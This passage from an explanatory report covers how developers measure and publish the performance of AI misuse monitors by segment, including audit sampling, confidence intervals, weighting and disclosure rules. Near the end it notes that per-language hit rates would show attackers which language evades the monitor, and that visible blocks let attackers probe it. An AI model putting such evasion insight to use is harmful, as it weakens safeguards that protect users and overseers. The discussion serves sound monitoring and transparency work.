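They propose using appeals to check a declared target. When a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence and under the same rules, it admits that the removal was a false alarm. Successful appeals therefore set a minimum for the number of false alarms, no matter how few users appeal or how unrepresentative they are. Suppose a platform promises 97% precision, removes a million items and reverses 47,000 removals. If all the reversals corrected false alarms, its precision is at most 95.3%. Even if 36% of the reversals were goodwill gestures or mistakes, the platform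 would still have missed its target.

A developer could do the same in segment C if alerts there lead to suspension. With a declared precision of 90%, at most 10 of the 109 suspensions may be wrong, so the eleventh genuine reversal shows the developer missed the target. The method is much less useful in segment A, where an alert might only move a conversation to a weaker model and few people would appeal. Agarwal and colleagues would have the developer use a criterion set in advance to report such a segment as uninformative rather than clean.

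Each reversal has to count toward the quarter in which the original decision was made, so a March suspension reversed in April belongs in the first quarter's figures.

### What medical journals ask for

Medical researchers follow checklists when they write up this kind of study. Under STARD, the checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, authors should report the full two-by-two table, confidence intervals, and the threshold for a positive result. They should also distinguish the subgroup analyses they planned from those they thought of later.

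Two further items in STARD concern the spectrum effect: a report should describe how severe the disease was in patients who had it, and which other conditions the remaining patients had. A report on a misuse monitor could similarly include a short description of the misuse events and the harmless lookalikes in each segment. A reader could then see, for example, that most misuse in segment C was blatant.

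Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for prediction models, researchers should report performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic groups. They should also report differences in performance between clusters, such as hospitals, if they examined them. The checklist sets no minimum performance and only makes unflattering results harder to leave out.

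### A report for segments A, B and C

Suppose the developer in the three-segment example reports on one quarter, during which neither the monitor nor the definition of misuse changed. Reviewers labelled every alert. They also labelled 10,000 random unflagged items from each of A and B, and every account in C. Among the unflagged items, they found no real events in A, one in B and ten in C.

| Entry | Question it answers | A: consumer chat | B: coding agents | C: accounts under investigation |
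|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | What does one alert refer to? | Conversation | Agent run | Account |
| Definition, fixed in advance | Which traffic belongs here? | Chats by accounts outside C | Coding runs by accounts outside C | Investigation open on the first day |
| Threshold | Could different settings explain a difference? | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Labelling | Could reviewers have found misses? | All alerts and 10,000 other items | All alerts and 10,000 other items | All accounts |
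| Volume | How many items do the rates apply to? | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Base rate | How common are real events? | 0.009% to 0.039% | 0.10% (0.09% to 0.15%) | 5.0% |
| Flag rate | How much traffic do alerts affect? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| Hit rate | What share of events does the monitor find? | At least 23% | 90% (62% to 99%) | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | How likely is an alert on a harmless item? | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
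| Likelihood ratio | How strongly does an alert change the odds? | At least 23 | 90 (62 to 99) | 90 |
| Precision | What share of alerts are real? | 0.9% | 8.3% | 83% |
| Net benefit, if one miss is as bad as 99 false alerts | Is it worth acting on alerts? | −11 | 80 | 90 |
| Advantage over flagging everything or nothing | How much of that is due to the monitor? | −11 | 80 | 9 |

The ranges are 95% limits, calculated with the rule of three in A and an exact binomial interval in B.

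Precision and net benefit in A are almost exact because reviewers read every alert, but the hit rate is not. The table gives only its lower limit, since an entry of 100% would be misleading and a blank would hide that alerts in A are informative. The report gives no reason to think that the monitor works worse in A than in B, but it doesn't rule that out.

C has no ranges because reviewers checked every account that quarter, which leaves no sampling error. A forecast for the next quarter still needs intervals, because it would rest on only 100 events. If accounts are independent, those intervals are 82% to 95% for the hit rate and roughly 57 to 141 for the likelihood ratio. A report should state which kind of uncertainty its intervals cover.

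Segments should be defined before the results are seen, because a developer who chooses them afterwards can nearly always find one in which the monitor looks good, or bad. *meval* calls this "HARKing" (hypothesising after the results are known). The definition must also not depend on the monitor's own alerts. Suppose each alert opened an investigation, and the account then counted towards C. If this added 40 real and 200 false alerts to C, the hit rate there would rise to 93%, but the false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to 10%. The likelihood ratio would fall from 90 to about 9, although the monitor hadn't changed. C in the table therefore includes only accounts with an investigation open on the first day.

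The cost ratio belongs in the table because net benefit can't be interpreted without it. Readers who disagree with the ratio can use their own to recalculate net benefit from the volume, flag rate and precision.

Segment reports also need a rule for corrections. The European Commission requires platforms that revise a published report to mark the new version, highlight the changes, explain the reasons, and keep every version public for five years. The same rule would suit reports on AI monitors, because reviewers often reconsider borderline cases and the definition of misuse can change.

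### One overall figure

Managers and journalists often want a single number for all segments. Hamill and Juras weight each segment's score by its number of items, which is reasonable for weather stations that each supply one observation a day. The same weighting can be misleading for a monitor whose segments differ in size by a factor of 500.

Suppose a second monitor has the same false-alarm rate of 1% everywhere but different hit rates.

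| | Hit rate in A | Hit rate in B | Hit rate in C | Average weighted by volume | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | **90%** |
| Second monitor | 95% | 90% | 70% | **94.5%** | 85% |

The second monitor ranks first with volume weights because segment A supplies 91% of all items, but it ranks lower with equal weights because it misses 30% of the events in segment C.

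Equal weights are right here if the aim is to find as many events as possible, because the first monitor finds 270 of the 300 events and the second finds 255. Volume weights favour the second monitor because they make the weight on A's hit rate depend on a million mostly harmless conversations. A hit rate is the share of events found, so the natural weights are the numbers of events, which are equal here. Volume weights are almost exactly right for false-alarm rates, which are computed over harmless items.

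A score that combines hits and false alarms, such as the Peirce score, has no natural weights for averaging across segments. The developer has to decide how much each segment matters, and should do so before seeing the results. Equal weights give a segment of 2,000 accounts as much influence as one of a million conversations. That is defensible if misuse in C is particularly dangerous, but not if someone simply split the traffic for convenience. For instance, splitting B into five products would raise coding agents' share of the total weight from a third to five sevenths.

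Total net benefit avoids part of this problem because every segment's result is in units of caught events, so the results can be added. The total is 159 for the first monitor and 144 for the second. If errors are more serious in one segment, the developer can use a different cost ratio there and state it.

### Running a monitor without skill through the calculation

Before publishing, the developer should follow Hamill and Juras's advice and put a monitor without skill through the same calculation. Suppose it flags items at random, at the same rate as the real monitor in each segment. The expected results are:

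| | A | B | C | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 with any weights |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 | **2.5 if pooled** |
| Net benefit | −101 | −10 | **+4** | −106 |
| Advantage over the better default | −101 | −10 | −76 | −187 |

Two figures fail the test. Pooling inflates the likelihood ratio to 2.5, so the developer should leave that figure out. Net benefit in segment C is positive because even random flags do more good than harm there under the chosen cost ratio. The last row of the segment report therefore gives the advantage over the better of flagging everything and flagging nothing, because the expected value of that advantage is never positive for random flags.

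These are averages, so the developer should also simulate the audit itself. In segment A, a random monitor would catch about one real event among its 10,089 alerts, and the sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain about one miss. In roughly 23% of simulated audits, reviewers would find at least one hit and no misses. The estimated hit rate would then be 100% and the likelihood ratio about 99, even though the monitor flags at random. The limits are much less misleading. With one hit and no misses, the rule of three allows up to 297 undiscovered events, so the likelihood ratio could be as low as 0.3. The real monitor's lower limit is 23 because it has 90 confirmed hits.

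### Mix or performance?

Suppose overall precision in the example rises from 2.4% to 2.7% in the next quarter. This small rise is the combined effect of two large changes. Chat traffic doubled at an unchanged base rate, and an update to the monitor cut the false-alarm rate in A from 1% to 0.6%.

To separate the two effects, the developer calculates what precision would have been if only one of them had occurred.

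| | Old false-alarm rate in A | New false-alarm rate in A |
|---|---|---|
| **Old traffic** | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| **New traffic** | 1.7% | 2.7% |

If we change the traffic first, the new mix lowers precision by 0.7 percentage points and the better monitor raises it by 1.0. If we change the monitor first, the better monitor raises precision by 1.3 points and the new mix lowers it by 1.0. Both calculations are correct. They differ because a lower false-alarm rate in A raises precision by more points when A makes up less of the traffic. A common solution is to average the two results, which gives about −0.9 for mix and +1.2 for performance. The developer should publish all four cells so readers can see how much the order matters.

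The calculation has to start from hit and false-alarm rates, not from each segment's precision. If the base rate in A halved and the monitor stayed the same, precision there would fall from 0.9% to about 0.45%. A decomposition based on segment precision would wrongly attribute that drop to a change in the monitor, when the cause was a fall in misuse.

Changes in the hit rate are harder to identify. If reviewers confirmed 120 hits in A instead of 90 on the same amount of traffic, either misuse had increased or the monitor had become better at finding it. An audit of 10,000 unflagged conversations is much too small to distinguish between these explanations. The developer can still report the rise in confirmed hits, but shouldn't attribute it to either one.

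The split also requires the rates before and after the change, not just how much they changed. For example, Anthropic's percentage reductions in fallbacks by product can't be split this way without each product's original rate.

### Segments too small to report

Suppose a fourth segment has 300 accounts and two real events, both of which the monitor caught. The hit rate is 100%, with an exact interval from 16% to 100%. If the developer combined four quarters and the monitor had caught all eight events, the lower limit would rise to 63%. Combining quarters works only if the monitor and the event definition stayed the same. Otherwise, the developer would do better to merge the segment with a similar one, under a rule fixed in advance. *meval* lets users set a minimum group size, but for rare misuse a minimum number of known events is more useful.

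In the European template, a zero means that something could have happened but didn't, and a blank means that the row doesn't apply to the service. A segment report needs a third entry, "not measured". Without it, a segment where nobody looked for misses would look the same as one where reviewers looked and found none.

### Privacy and misuse of the report

Small segments can also expose people. If a report shows one real event among the twelve accounts of a recognisable customer, colleagues may be able to guess whose account it was. Leaving out that row isn't enough if the report also gives a total. If the total is 300 events and segments A and B had 100 each, anyone can work out that the hidden segment, C, had 100. The developer would have to hide a second segment, round the total or merge C with another segment.

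The report could also help attackers. If they saw a hit rate of 90% in English and 40% in another language, they would know which language to use. But if the developer publishes nothing, users of that language won't learn that the monitor protects them poorly. As a compromise, the developer could give regulators or outside auditors the full report and publish a shorter version without hit rates and thresholds. The shorter version could still include false-alarm rates and precision, which matter most to harmless users and are less useful to somebody trying to avoid detection.

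The shorter version has to leave out more than the hit rate, because readers can recover it in two ways:

- hit rate = precision × flag rate ÷ base rate
- hit rate = likelihood ratio × false-alarm rate

In C, both give 90%, so the developer would also have to withhold the base rate and the likelihood ratio, the figures readers need most to compare segments. Publishing these figures after fixing a weak segment would preserve more of the report's value.

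The case for withholding a monitor's hit rates is stronger when alerts go silently to a review team. If users can instead tell from a blocked request or a switch to another model that they triggered the monitor, attackers can estimate its hit rate in each language by testing it.
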